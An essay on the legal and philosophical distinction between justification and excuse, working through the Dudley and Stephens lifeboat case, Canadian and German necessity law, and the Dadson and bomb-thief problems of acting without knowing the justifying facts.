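# Justification and excuse: permissible harm, blameless wrongdoing and the risks AI companies impose

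## The difference between justifying an act and excusing an agent

In criminal law and moral philosophy, a justification is a reason why an act that would otherwise be an offence or a wrong was permissible in the circumstances. An excuse is a reason why a person who did wrong is not blameworthy for it. Lawyers and philosophers use the distinction to classify the defences of people who admit causing harm but deny that they deserve punishment or reproach for it.

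Suppose a woman smashes the window of a locked car to rescue a small child from dangerous heat, and a man smashes the same window in another case because a gunman will shoot him if he refuses. Both have deliberately destroyed someone else's property, and a criminal court would probably acquit both. The woman would argue that she did the right thing, while the man, on the usual reading, would accept that breaking the window was wrong but argue that nobody could fairly expect him to defy the gunman.

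The man pleads duress, meaning that he did wrong because another person threatened serious harm. But a window matters far less than a life, so one could say that he too did the right thing. The American criminal lawyer George Fletcher notes in his encyclopaedia entry *Excuse* that some scholars class duress as a justification for this reason, though he says it is more commonly treated as an excuse. Duress is more clearly an excuse if the gunman orders the man to kill two strangers. Weighing the harms could not make it right to obey, yet many people would hesitate to blame the man as they would blame an ordinary murderer.

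### Other answers to an accusation

An offence is conduct that the criminal law prohibits, done with whatever intention or knowledge the definition of the crime requires. Justification and excuse are two ways to answer a charge of committing an offence. The table compares them with three others, using the broken window as the charge.

| Answer | Example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of the offence | "I was at home that night." | The accused did not do what the law prohibits. |
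| Justification | "There was a child in the car." | The accused did it, and it was permissible. |
| Excuse | "He had a gun to my head." | The accused did wrong but is not to blame. |
| Exemption | "She is five years old." | Nobody can hold the accused to ordinary standards of responsibility. |
| Procedural bar | "I am an accredited diplomat." | The court may not try the case, whatever happened. |

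A justification differs from a denial in that it defends conduct that needs defending. Killing a fly needs no defence because no law prohibits it. Killing an attacker does need one, and Fletcher observes in a companion entry, *Justification*, that a sense of regret survives even when the killing was right. In *Fletcher on Offences and Defences*, the Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner (2004) uses a test from the theorist Kenneth Campbell, under which conduct needs justifying only if there is a general reason against conduct of that kind. There is a general reason not to injure people, so a victim's consent can at most justify the injury, but there is no general reason not to have sex, so consensual sex is not rape and needs no justification.

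Exemptions are harder to tell from excuses. Fletcher doesn't separate them and treats insanity as the model excuse, but Gardner does. In his encyclopaedia entry *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, he considers people who kill a partner after repeated abuse. They may plead that they had to defend themselves, that the abuser provoked them, or that the abuse had made them mentally ill. Someone who pleads provocation admits that the killing was a mistake but still presents it as a reasonable person's reaction. Someone who pleads illness no longer claims to have reacted reasonably. Gardner thinks a defendant might well prefer to plead provocation even where illness would more surely avoid conviction, because people want others to judge them as reasonable beings. That seems a good enough reason to keep a separate word for exemptions, which free a five-year-old from blame without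 the kind of explanation that a terrified adult could offer.

Procedural bars, such as diplomatic immunity, an earlier trial for the same crime and, in some countries, the passage of time, can protect a person regardless of guilt. The philosopher Marcia Baron remarks in *Excuses, Excuses* that justifications and excuses are much more like each other than like immunity, because both exculpate.

Blame comes in degrees, and a partial excuse reduces it without removing it. Criminal courts handle such pleas awkwardly, because a defendant is either convicted or not. Provocation, for instance, has traditionally reduced murder to manslaughter, and a plea that fails as a defence may still lead to a shorter sentence.

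### How the distinction developed

In early English law the distinction could decide whether a killer kept his life and property. According to *§ 17.01. Historical Overview*, a section of an American textbook, a court acquitted a justified killer, while an excused one faced death and the forfeiture of his property like any convict. A pardon from the Crown could save him from execution, but he still lost his property. Fletcher describes the typical excused killer as a man in a sudden brawl who retreated as far as he could and then killed to save himself. At common law he was not considered wholly blameless. A statute of 1532 recognised a separate right of innocent people to defend themselves against aggressors, and those who killed under it forfeited nothing. Over time pardons became a formality and excused killers recovered their property by writ, so the practical difference shrank.

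Philosophers took the subject up again after J. L. Austin's 1956 address "A Plea for Excuses", reprinted in *Philosophical Papers* (Austin 1961), which gave the contrast the form in which most people now learn it. In a justification "we accept responsibility but deny that it was bad", while in an excuse we admit that it was bad but do not accept full responsibility, or any. In Austin's example, I have a justification for dropping a tea-tray if I did it to head off an emotional storm, and an excuse if I dropped it because there was a wasp. Austin also noticed that "blame" covers two complaints. Someone who blames me may disapprove of what I did, which calls for a justification, or may hold me responsible for something plainly bad, which calls for an excuse. He thought some pleas were hard to classify. A man who says that his victim provoked him may mean that passion took him over, or that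 the injury entitled him to hit back, and Austin found real uncertainty about which.

Jeremy Bentham gave the best-known explanation of why the law excuses anyone. He argued on utilitarian grounds that punishment exists to deter, and that punishing the insane is pointless because the threat of it cannot deter them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this a "spectacular nonsequitur", as Fletcher reports in *Excuse*. Punishing the insane may still deter other people, perhaps including some who hope to fake insanity, and a utilitarian would have to count that benefit. Fletcher concludes that the case for excuses must rest on justice to the particular defendant, and theorists have argued ever since about what that justice requires.

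Fletcher's *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978) gave the distinction a place in the structure of criminal liability. As the philosopher Herbert Fingarette explains in *Rethinking Criminal Law Excuses*, his 1980 review of the book, liability requires that a person committed a wrongful act (wrongdoing) and that the wrong is attributable to that person (attribution). A justification defeats the first requirement and an excuse defeats the second. Common-law courts had tended to confuse the two by treating an excuse as proof that some element of the crime, such as intent, was missing. Fingarette agreed with Fletcher that this produced fictions. An insane killer may plan for weeks, know exactly what he is doing and know that it is a crime. A court that says he lacked intent invents a fact to excuse him, when there is already a good reason to do so.

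The scheme rests on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Some rules guide the public's conduct, and justifications are exceptions written into them. I can reason, when deciding how to act, that I may kill if that is the only way to stop someone from murdering me. Excuses belong to rules for judges and juries, who decide afterwards whether to hold a person accountable. Nobody can coherently reason that he may kill because he is insane. Fletcher adds that a person who breaks the law while counting on an excuse weakens that excuse, because he chose to act with it in mind.

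The one serious fault Fingarette found is that Fletcher sometimes uses "wrongful act" for any breach of a legal prohibition and sometimes for a moral wrong that deserves condemnation. Yet Fletcher concedes that some offences, such as many possession offences, are morally neutral. Breaking the law is therefore not in itself the moral wrong for which, on Fletcher's theory, offenders deserve punishment.

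In *Criminal Law Defenses*, Paul Robinson (1982) set out to order defences as systematically as modern codes already ordered offences. He sorted them into five groups. The first two concern the offence itself: failures of proof, where the prosecution cannot establish an element, and modifications that narrow the definition of a crime. The next two are justifications and excuses. The last group consists of what he called non-exculpatory defences, such as immunity, which protect some public interest even though they may let a guilty person go free. Robinson later defined justified conduct as conduct that the law would encourage, or at least tolerate, if the same situation arose again, and excused conduct as conduct that people ought to avoid even then.

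On Gardner's account, a legal prohibition gives people a reason not to do something and also excludes the reasons they might have for doing it. The law against damaging property excludes anger, haste and curiosity as grounds for smashing a car window, and at first it excludes the child's danger as well. When the law grants a justification, it allows certain reasons to count again. The child's danger can then be weighed against the owner's interest in an undamaged car, and it outweighs that interest. Gardner holds that the agent must act for that reason to be justified. He also holds that the owner's interest still counts after being outweighed, so it would have been better if nobody had needed to break the window.

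### What the distinction is supposed to decide

Justification and excuse both now normally lead to acquittal, because a criminal court only has to decide whether to convict, and either plea is a sufficient reason not to. Some theorists still care about the difference. Gardner's reasons are mainly moral. He thinks courts cannot develop the law intelligently, or treat defendants properly, unless they understand why a defence is a defence. Others believe that whether a defence is classed as a justification or an excuse affects people besides the defendant, and their claims are specific enough that a hard case could refute them.

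The best-known difference between justification and excuse is whether others may resist the act. Western legal systems generally allow self-defence only against unlawful force. A police officer who uses necessary force in a valid arrest has a justification, so the person under arrest may not fight back. An insane attacker has at most an excuse or an exemption, so the attack remains unlawful and the victim may use force to stop it. On the standard view, these cases reflect a general rule that people may resist an excused act but not a justified one.

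Whether an act is justified or excused also affects who may help. Fletcher describes justifications as universal, so if a victim may defend herself, a stranger may defend her too. Excuses are personal to whoever is under the pressure, although German law has extended one of them to a person who acts to save a relative or someone else close. The same reasoning applies to accomplices. In the textbook section *§ 17.05 Justification versus Excuse*, the American criminal lawyer Joshua Dressler imagines someone who supplies the gun for a killing. If the killer used it in justified self-defence, the supplier has helped with a lawful act and should go free. If the killer acted under an insane delusion, a sane supplier may still be guilty of murder. In *Unjustified*, Gabriel Chin (2009) doubts that the helper's liability depends on whether the killing is labelled justified or excused. Under modern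 codes it depends on what the helper did and believed, so a person who means to assist a murder but happens to assist a lawful killing is still liable for an attempt.

Who owes compensation is less settled. An excused wrongdoer may owe it for having wronged the victim, but someone who acted permissibly may owe it too. The woman who saved the child, for example, may still owe the owner a new window. Chin quotes a provision of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drew up as a pattern for state legislatures, that leaves every civil remedy in place even where the defendant's conduct was justifiable. Fletcher accepted in 1978 that justified harm might support a claim for damages.

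Dressler argues that the distinction matters to the public because criminal law works as a rough moral compass. A woman deciding whether to kill her abusive partner while he sleeps should be able to learn whether the law treats that as right, as wrong but forgivable, or as a crime. Courts that confuse justification with excuse may endorse conduct they meant only to forgive. Chin replies that acquittals carry no such message and could not easily be made to. A jury must acquit whenever a reasonable doubt remains, even if that doubt rests on a claim of self-defence that is probably false. An acquittal is also valid if six jurors accept an alibi while the other six think no crime occurred. This is a strong objection to drawing moral lessons from a jury's acquittal, but it is much weaker where judges give written reasons or where the condemnation comes from someone other than a criminal court.

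### Doubts about the line

The Model Penal Code's drafters doubted that they could draw sensible lines between justification and excuse, and they thought the distinction was not worth the added complexity. West Germany's 1975 code, by contrast, included a general justification for choosing the lesser evil and a separate excuse for people who act under threats or in desperate circumstances. So a legislature can write the distinction into a statute, but that does not show that it holds up in difficult cases.

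Kent Greenawalt, in "The Perplexing Borders of Justification and Excuse" (1984), argued that the standard tests for distinguishing justification from excuse fit ordinary usage badly. Among his critics, his former student Heidi Hurd gives the fullest account of his argument, in "Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability" (1999). Greenawalt thought the most one could say was that justified acts are warranted, meaning that the agent had good reasons at the time, and that excused acts are unwarranted acts for which the agent is not to blame. In one of his cases, a woman shoots a man circling her house because she reasonably believes he has come to kill her, but he is there to read the meter. She had good reasons and so, for Greenawalt, a justification, yet surely the meter reader may shoot back. In another case, John attacks Mike with a knife and Mike draws his own in self-defence.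 Arnold, who is far stronger than either, could seize both men by the wrist and make them drop their weapons. Greenawalt says Arnold may do so, although Mike was acting justifiably. If both judgments are right, it is sometimes permissible to resist a justified act.

Hurd answers that Greenawalt, by following everyday speech, blurs two questions. One is whether the act was wrong, which depends on whether the best moral theory permits it, whatever the agent believed. The other is whether the agent was culpable, which is settled by the agent's beliefs. The woman who shot at the meter reader did wrong without being culpable, so she has an excuse, and this explains why he had a right to defend himself. Hurd accepts that this departs from the way people talk, for the sake of clarity. Her answer works well for cases of mistake, but how it applies to the two knives is less clear, since nobody there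 has misread the attack. A defender of the standard picture would have to hold that Mike's justification lapses once Arnold can end the fight safely, which is arguable, but most people would not have thought to say it about Mike.

Prison escapes expose a different weakness. In 1974 a California court allowed a defence to prisoners who had escaped to avoid a threatened rape. Fletcher argues that the prisoners have only an excuse, because guards must have the right to stop such escapes and nobody may resist a justified act. Greenawalt prefers to say that the prisoner and the guard can both be justified, because the guard may reasonably fear that the prisoner will never come back. Hurd agrees with Fletcher that two people in conflict cannot both be justified, but points out that a guard who knew the prisoner would return once safe might not be justified in stopping him. Fletcher first decides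 who may resist, then infers whether the escape was justified or excused. That inference cannot also explain why the guards may resist, so anyone who wants to use the distinction to settle what third parties may do needs an independent way of telling whether the original act was permissible.

Mitchell Berman (2003), in *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*, accepts that there is a legal distinction but denies that it matches the moral one. Most theorists say that a justified defendant did nothing morally wrong and that an excused defendant did wrong without being morally blameworthy. Berman argues that, for the purposes of criminal law, the difference is only that a justified act is not a crime, whereas an excused defendant has committed a crime that the court may not punish. This is close to Fletcher's two kinds of rule, without the moral content. Legislators may draw the boundaries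 for reasons of fairness, deterrence or ease of proof, so the law will sometimes condemn morally justified conduct or permit conduct that is morally wrong. Legal excuses can also differ from moral ones. For most of its history, English law has refused to accept duress as a defence to murder. Under that rule, a court would convict a man who killed because someone threatened to shoot him, whether or not he was morally to blame.

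## Dudley and Stephens: necessity as a justification and as an excuse

Dudley and Stephens is the most famous English case on necessity, the plea that the agent did harm to avert a greater or otherwise unavoidable harm. On 5 July 1884 a storm wrecked the yacht Mignonette about 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. Her crew of four escaped in an open boat: Thomas Dudley, the captain; Edwin Stephens; a sailor named Brooks; and Richard Parker, a boy of seventeen.

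They had two small tins of turnips and no water. On the fourth day they caught a turtle, which lasted until the twelfth, and for the next eight days they ate nothing and drank only the rain they could catch in their oilskin capes. Dudley and Stephens suggested to Brooks that somebody should die to save the rest, but Brooks disagreed. Dudley then proposed drawing lots. Brooks refused, and nobody asked Parker. On 25 July, with no ship in sight, Dudley signalled that they had better kill the boy. Stephens agreed, but Brooks again did not. Parker was lying in the bottom of the boat, helpless from hunger and from drinking sea water. Dudley said a prayer, told him that his time had come and put a knife into his throat. All three men fed on the body until a passing ship picked them up on the fourth day after the killing.

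These facts come from the jury's special verdict, which set out findings and left the judges to decide whether they amounted to murder. *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, the report of the Queen's Bench Division case, prints the verdict in full. The jurors found that the men would probably have died within those four days if they had not eaten Parker, that Parker was weaker and likely to have died before them, and that there was no more need to kill him than to kill one of the men. On 9 December Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, announced that all five judges considered the killing murder. The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, but the Crown commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment.

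### What Lord Coleridge denied

Lord Coleridge did not separate justification from excuse. At one point he wrote that the killing was murder unless it could be "justified by some well recognised excuse". Even so, his arguments divide fairly easily into those about justification and those about excuse.

Most of the arguments against a justification concern precedent. Counsel for the sailors cited old definitions of murder that seemed to let a man kill to save his own life, and Lord Coleridge replied that the old writers had meant self-defence. He relied mainly on the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale. Hale imagined a man whose attacker will spare him only if he kills an innocent bystander. Hale said the man may kill the attacker, but "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent". Hale also thought that a starving man who steals food commits a felony, so he would hardly have let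 a starving man kill. Francis Bacon, however, had called it "justifiable" for a drowning man to push another off a plank. Lord Coleridge found no authority for this except Bacon's own, and said that if Bacon meant it as a general rule, it was not the law.

His moral arguments against a justification don't depend on the precedents. He argued that people sometimes have a duty to die, as a captain may for his crew or a crew for its passengers, so an act isn't right just because it keeps someone alive. He added that nobody could say how to compare the value of lives, that the plea would leave that comparison to the person who stood to gain from it, and that Dudley and Stephens had picked the weakest person in the boat.

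Lord Coleridge also argued that the killing was pointless. If a ship had come the next day, the men would have killed for nothing, and if no ship had come at all, they would have died anyway. He left out what actually happened, which is that the ship came late enough that the men needed the food but soon enough that the food saved them.

None of these arguments shows that the two men deserved blame. Lord Coleridge himself called the temptation terrible and admitted that judges must sometimes "lay down rules which we could not ourselves satisfy". But he held that a man may not call temptation an excuse just because he might have given in to it himself, or let compassion for a criminal change the definition of the crime. If the law was too severe on someone, he said, the Sovereign could show mercy.

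The judgment is weaker on excuse than on justification. An excuse would not have changed the definition of murder, because people who plead an excuse accept that they did wrong. Lord Coleridge needed a reason to punish people for failing to meet a standard that he might have failed to meet himself. The closest he came to giving one was a warning that criminals would hide behind the plea, but a court could address that danger by confining the plea to extreme cases. The commutation gave the two men much of what an excuse would have given them. It left the finding of murder in place and removed most of the punishment, much as pardons had once saved excused killers from execution. Unlike an excuse, which a defendant can claim as a right, the commutation was an act of mercy that the Crown could have refused.

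The jury's findings offer better evidence against an excuse. Brooks had starved for as long as the others and still would not agree to the killing. But he ate his share of the body, so he never faced the consequences of his refusal.

### Counting the lives

Under the lesser-evils test, an act is justified if it averts a greater harm than it causes and no less harmful course was available. The best-known version is section 3.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). It justifies conduct that a person "believes to be necessary to avoid a harm or evil" to himself or someone else if the harm "sought to be avoided by such conduct is greater" than the harm that the offence exists to prevent. To protect the legislature's decisions, the section rules out the plea if another provision deals with the specific situation or if a legislative purpose to exclude the plea plainly appears.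 The person has to believe that the act is necessary, but the court decides which harm is greater.

Someone who negligently causes the emergency, or negligently misjudges the need to act, loses the defence to any charge for which negligence is enough. He could still use it against a charge of intentional murder.

This wording does not exclude homicide. If nobody in the boat acts, all four people die, whereas if Dudley kills Parker, the other three live. Parker is already dying, so the killing may shorten his life by only a few days.

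The men could not know whether a ship would come, so the calculation has to include chances. Let *p* be the chance that a ship arrives soon enough to save all four without a killing. Let *q* be the chance that it arrives later, when only people who have eaten will still be alive. Without a killing, the expected number of deaths is 4(1 − *p*). With one, Parker dies and the others die only if no ship arrives in either period, so the expected number is 1 + 3(1 − *p* − *q*). The first figure minus the second is 3*q* − *p*, so the killing lowers the expected number of deaths if *q* is more than a third of *p*.

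If the chance of an early ship (*p*) is 10% and the chance of a later one is 30%, the expected number of deaths is 3.6 without the killing and 2.8 with it. If the chances are 30% and 5% instead, the killing slightly raises the expected number of deaths, from 2.8 to 2.95. These percentages are invented, but the jury found no appreciable chance of saving anyone except by killing somebody, which puts *p* close to zero. The chance of a later ship may have been small too, but on that finding the killing still lowers the expected number of deaths.

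It is harder to show that no less harmful course was available. If Parker was likely to die first, the men could have waited and eaten his body without killing him. The jury also found that somebody had to be killed, but both findings can be true only if the others would have been past saving by the time Parker died. The jury did not say whether they would have been.

American legislatures have been reluctant to adopt the test. The foreword to the Code lists thirty-four state codes it influenced in some part, but Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, documents that most states and the federal government have refused to enact any general defence of necessity. The states that did enact one restricted it heavily.

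### Parker's rights and the choice of victim

Killing Parker went against his right not to be killed, and so infringed it. It also violated the right if it was unjustified, which depends on whether saving three other people can justify killing someone who threatens nobody. The lesser-evils test weighs Parker's death against the lives it saved. A common objection is that the right not to be killed would then protect people only until others had enough to gain from their deaths. In the usual example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and using his organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, even though it would save more people than killing Parker did.

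A defender of Dudley can reply that the visitor would otherwise have lived, while Parker had very little life left to lose. That difference makes the lifeboat a harder case than the hospital. But the reply also makes Parker's weakness the reason for choosing him, and anyone strong could make the same argument about anyone sufficiently ill.

Drawing lots would have met part of this objection. If one of the four had to die for the others to live, a fair draw would have given each a three-in-four chance of being spared, and Parker would have had as much reason to accept it as anyone. Dudley's choice gave him no chance. In *United States v. Holmes*, an American case of 1842, sailors had thrown passengers overboard to save themselves, and the court thought a ballot should have decided who died. Lord Coleridge agreed that the sailors had no right to do this but found the court's point about the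 ballot "somewhat strange".

A lottery is also fair only to people who agree to take part, and Brooks had refused. But Dudley and Stephens could have drawn lots between themselves. Just as many people would have lived, and the person who died would have accepted the risk. English law would still have treated the killing as murder, because a victim's consent is no defence, but it would have been much harder to say that the men had wronged Parker.

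The fuller report, the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, ends with a further objection from another judge, Sir William Grove. He argued that if the two men were justified in killing Parker and no ship had come, two of the three survivors would have been justified in killing the third, and the stronger of the last two in killing the weaker. Three people could then have been justifiably killed to give the fourth a chance of living.

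The lesser-evils test does not clearly prevent this series of killings. The first takes one life to save three, and the second takes one to save two. The last takes one to save one, which fails the test if the court compares the life taken with the life saved, but passes if it compares one death with the two that would otherwise occur. Section 3.02 does not specify which comparison to make when the victim is dying anyway.

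### Perka: necessity as an excuse only

A legal system can reject this arithmetic and still decline to punish people who act in desperation. The Supreme Court of Canada took that course in *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), a case about drug smugglers. According to the headnote, a ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed mechanical trouble in bad weather, made for the Canadian coast and ran aground. The captain feared it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. The Crown charged them with importing the drug, and a jury acquitted them. The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial, partly because the judge had not dealt with whether the crew had any reasonable legal alternative.

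Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the majority, accepted necessity only as an excuse. The University of Western Ontario's *Is necessity an excuse or a justification?*, a set of course notes, quotes his two objections to a lesser-evils justification. He thought it would make the criminal law too subjective and would invite courts to "second-guess the legislature" on social policy. He based the excuse on human weakness, reasoning that in some emergencies the instinct to save oneself or others is so strong that a humane legal system cannot insist on obedience. The act is still wrong, and the excuse "implies no vindication of the deeds of the actor", according to a summary of his reasons that the Nova Scotia Courts later quoted.

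Dickson called such acts morally involuntary, meaning that the agent had no realistic choice. The courts judge this by how much pressure society can expect a normal person to resist. The agent may still control his body, as Dudley did when he chose to use the knife.

In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), the case of a father who had killed his severely disabled daughter, the Supreme Court of Canada set out three conditions for the defence. The danger must be imminent, there must be no reasonable legal alternative, and the harm done must be proportionate to the harm avoided. The first two depend on what the accused reasonably believed, given his circumstances, while the court judges proportion for itself. The harm avoided need only be comparable to the harm done, which makes the Canadian excuse more generous on this point than section 3.02.

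Dudley and Stephens would have a respectable case. They were days from death with no ship in sight, and the three lives they were trying to save were at least comparable with the one they took. A prosecutor would answer that they could have waited for Parker to die, and that Brooks had shown a normal person could resist the pressure. The greater difficulty is that they killed someone, whereas *Perka* concerned a cargo of marijuana, and there is disagreement over whether the defence should extend to homicide. *Necessity and Death*, an article comparing *Latimer* with an English case about conjoined twins, argues that courts should reject it for all intentional killings.

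Dickson's account fits the lifeboat better than it fits easier cases. A woman who breaks a car window to save a child from the heat does the right thing, and she may be calm when she does it. It seems odd to say that she did wrong under a pressure she could not be expected to resist. *A Choice Among Values* (Berger 2002) rejects moral involuntariness as the basis of the defence and argues that necessity is a justification.

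Justice Bertha Wilson, who wrote separately in *Perka v The Queen*, allowed necessity as a justification only where the accused was carrying out a duty recognised by law; a charitable motive was not enough. Her version would protect the child's parent but perhaps not a passer-by. It would hardly help Dudley, who as captain had a duty to look after Parker. *Necessity as a Justification*, a critique of the case, points out that both opinions borrowed from Fletcher's classification of defences.

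### Sections 34 and 35 of the German Criminal Code

German law has separate provisions for necessity as a justification and necessity as an excuse. Section 34, the justification, covers a person who averts a present danger to life, limb, liberty, property or another legal interest when there is no other way to avert it. The interest protected must substantially outweigh the interest harmed, and the act must be an appropriate means. The woman at the car window easily meets these conditions.

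Necessity does not justify the killing of Parker in Dudley. On the prevailing German view, nobody may weigh human lives against each other by number, so saving three lives does not substantially outweigh taking one. The killing was therefore unlawful.

Section 35 is an excuse and does not require a comparison of harms. A person acts without guilt if he commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty from himself, a relative or someone close to him, and could not avert it in any other way. Stephens fits this description if waiting for Parker to die would not have saved him. He might fit it even if he had killed two people to save only himself.

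The excuse does not apply to a person who could be expected to accept the danger, for instance because he caused it or because of a special legal relationship. A storm caused the danger here, but Dudley was the captain, and a court might hold that his position required him to accept more danger than Stephens had to. If so, he would lose both the excuse and the reduced sentence that section 35 otherwise allows in such cases. It is doubtful whether a captain's duty extends to accepting almost certain death. Still, the German provisions could lead to different verdicts for two men who took part in the same killing, whereas the two would be treated alike under the English judgment or by counting lives.

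The Model Penal Code has no excuse like section 35 for people in a lifeboat. Its excuse of duress requires someone to use or threaten unlawful force, so it does not cover people who kill because they are starving. Under the Code, Dudley would therefore be guilty unless the killing was justified.

| Rule | Type of defence | Comparison of harms | Result for the lifeboat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English judgment of 1884 | None | None | Murder |
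| Model Penal Code, section 3.02 | Justification | Harm averted must be greater | Arguably justified, if waiting would not have worked |
| *Perka* and *Latimer* | Excuse | Harm averted must be comparable or greater | Possibly excused, if the defence extends to killing |
| German Code, section 34 | Justification | Interest protected must substantially outweigh the other | Not justified |
| German Code, section 35 | Excuse | None | Stephens probably excused, Dudley less certainly |

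### If Parker had fought back

Suppose Parker had woken with enough strength to seize the knife. If Dudley was justified in killing him, on the standard view Parker would have had no right to resist. If Dudley had only an excuse, the attack was unlawful and Parker could have killed him in self-defence.

The second answer is much easier to accept, which is some reason to treat the killing as excused at most. It is not a conclusive reason, because someone who agrees with Greenawalt that people may sometimes resist a justified act could say that Dudley was justified and that Parker was still permitted to fight him.

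What a bystander may do also depends on whether the killing was justified or only excused. If it was justified, a sailor on a nearby raft, with a rifle but no food to share, could lawfully have helped Dudley and, on the standard view, could not have defended Parker. If it was only excused, the sailor could lawfully have shot Dudley to save the boy. Had he shot Parker to save the men, section 35 would have excused him only if one of them was a relative or someone close to him. Even if Dudley was excused, the sailor could have been guilty under German law of aiding an unlawful killing just by throwing him a knife. Brooks could also have defended Parker, but if he had held the boy down instead, he could have claimed the excuse himself, because his own life was in danger too.

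## Dadson and the bomb thief: justification by facts, by reasons and by mistake

Unlike Dudley and Stephens, the defendant in *R. v. Dadson* (1850) acted without knowing the facts on which his defence relied. Dadson was a constable guarding a wood, and he shot a man named Waters in the leg as Waters ran off with stolen timber. English law let an officer shoot a fleeing felon if there was no other way to catch him, but stealing wood was a felony only for a thief who already had two convictions for it. Waters had two such convictions, but Dadson did not know about them. The court upheld Dadson's conviction, holding that he was "not justified in firing at Waters" because he was unaware of the felony.

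Paul Robinson's bomb thief is a more extreme example. The thief takes an unattended bag from a crowded place, hoping to sell whatever is inside. The bag contains a bomb, and by carrying it away he unknowingly saves the people nearby.

Dadson and the thief had a good reason to act but didn't know it. A person can also reasonably believe she has a good reason when she has none. Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, imagines a man who rushes at a woman, shouting and waving a samurai sword. She reasonably believes that he is about to kill her, so she kills him, but he was no threat to anyone.

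### The facts alone

Robinson holds that what actually happened determines whether an act was justified. In his view, the law allows self-defence and similar defences because a greater harm avoided or a greater good achieved outweighs the harm done. In *Competing Theories of Justification* (1996), he calls this a "deeds" theory and contrasts it with a "reasons" theory, on which justification depends on why the person acted. He had already defended the idea in *A Theory of Justification* (1975), reasoning that without harm the criminal law has nothing to avenge, so a beneficial act should not concern it.

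On this theory, both Dadson's shot and the theft of the bag were justified. Anyone who knew about the bomb would have wanted the bag taken, whoever took it and whatever their motive. The woman was not justified in killing the man, because he was innocent and his death prevented no harm, but she has an excuse because her mistake was reasonable.

Robinson argues that the thief is still guilty of attempted theft, because he believed he was taking someone's property purely for gain and did everything he thought a theft required. He is like a man who fires into an empty bed because he thinks his enemy is asleep in it. Dadson would also be guilty of an attempt, because he believed he was shooting a petty thief.

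### Knowing the facts

Fletcher replied to Robinson in his 1975 article "The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason". His position, as Gardner explains it, is that facts alone can show that no offence took place, but they cannot justify an offence that did. The English case *R. v. Deller* (1952) illustrates the first point. Deller sold a car and told the buyer that no finance was owing on it. He thought he was lying, but the finance agreement was legally void, so what he said was true. The offence required a false statement, so he had not committed it, despite his dishonesty.

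Dadson, by contrast, did what the law prohibits, because he shot a man. For Fletcher, the shooting was justified only if Dadson knew the facts that permitted it. He didn't know them, so he is guilty of the full offence and not just of an attempt, and the thief is guilty of theft. Fletcher classes the woman's mistake as "putative" self-defence, which is an excuse.

One difficulty is that a legislature could turn Dadson's case into Deller's by redrafting the offence. If the statute had prohibited shooting anyone except a fleeing felon, Dadson would not have broken it. Gardner accepts that there is no general test of which facts belong in the definition of an offence and which in a defence, and that legal systems may differ. It is uncomfortable for a man's guilt to depend on how the offence is drafted, though the same is true of much else in criminal law.

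### Acting for the reason

In *Justifications and Reasons*, Gardner argues that an act is justified only if there is an undefeated reason for it and the agent acts for that reason, so merely knowing of the reason is not enough. He distinguishes guiding reasons, which bear on what a person ought to do, from explanatory reasons, for which the person actually acts. A guiding reason is undefeated if opposing reasons neither outweigh it nor rule it out.

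In a short restatement of *Justifications and Reasons*, Gardner uses the example of mowing his lawn when the fine weather, the long grass and his need for exercise together outweigh the case for staying in to finish a paper. He is justified if he mows because it is a nice day, even if he never thinks of the other reasons. He is not justified if he mows at daybreak to annoy neighbours who have done nothing to deserve it, however good the reasons for mowing at that hour.

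Criminal law is stricter than this, because a defence allows only a few reasons for breaking a prohibition. The danger to the crowd is one of them, but the thief acted only in the hope of profit, which is not. Dadson fired because Waters was stealing wood, and that did not permit a shooting unless Waters was also a felon.

Gardner admits that guiding reasons exist to guide people's actions and not their motives, which he calls the grain of truth in Robinson's view. But reasons can guide people only by motivating them, so he thinks that a rational person always acts for some undefeated reason. On that principle, a reason that the agent overlooked cannot help to justify the act. A thief cannot justify his theft by pointing to the bomb, because he must still name an undefeated reason on which he acted, and if he has one, he does not need to mention the bomb.

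Gardner defends his principle as a method, because he thinks people who follow it are more likely to do what they ought to do. Robinson has a good reply, which is that a bad method sometimes produces the right result. The thief reasoned badly but still did what anyone with full knowledge would have wanted. Gardner's argument shows what was wrong with the thief's reasoning, which an attempt conviction already punishes, but it is harder to see how it shows that taking the bag was wrong.

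Gardner and Fletcher agree about Dadson and the thief, but they would disagree about a constable who knew of Waters's convictions and shot him purely out of hatred. He would meet Fletcher's requirement of knowledge but not Gardner's requirement that he act for the right reason. The judges in *Dadson* did not have to choose between these requirements, because nobody can act on a fact he doesn't know. As Gardner points out, they held that Dadson's ignorance defeated his plea, not that knowledge would have been enough. Gardner's test requires only one acceptable reason, so a constable who hated Waters but also wanted to arrest a felon would pass.

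### Reasonable mistakes

Gardner excuses the woman with the swordsman because her belief was justified even though her act was not. She had an undefeated reason to believe she was in danger, and she believed it for that reason. This explains why the law usually requires a mistake to be reasonable. If she had taken a harmless man for a killer out of prejudice, her belief would have been unjustified and would not have excused her. On this account, a company that reasonably but wrongly believed it was lowering the total risk from AI would be excused but not justified.

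In *Williams* and *Beckford*, both reported in 1987, English courts accepted honest mistakes about the need for self-defence even if the mistakes were unreasonable. They reasoned that a defendant who makes such a mistake lacks the state of mind that the crime requires. Gardner calls the rule absurd because it makes the absence of self-defence a hidden element of every offence.

American law generally treats a reasonable belief in the need for force as enough for a justification rather than only an excuse, as Finkelstein (1996) explains in *Self-Defense as a Rational Excuse*. Ferzan (2011), in *Justification and Excuse*, groups theories of justification as objective, subjective and dual. Robinson's theory is objective, the American rule is subjective, and Gardner's theory is dual because it requires both the right facts and the right reason.

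| What justifies | Dadson | The bomb thief | The mistaken defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts (Robinson) | Justified, but guilty of an attempt | Justified, but guilty of an attempt | Excused |
| The facts, if the agent knows them (Fletcher) | Guilty of the full offence | Guilty of the full offence | Excused |
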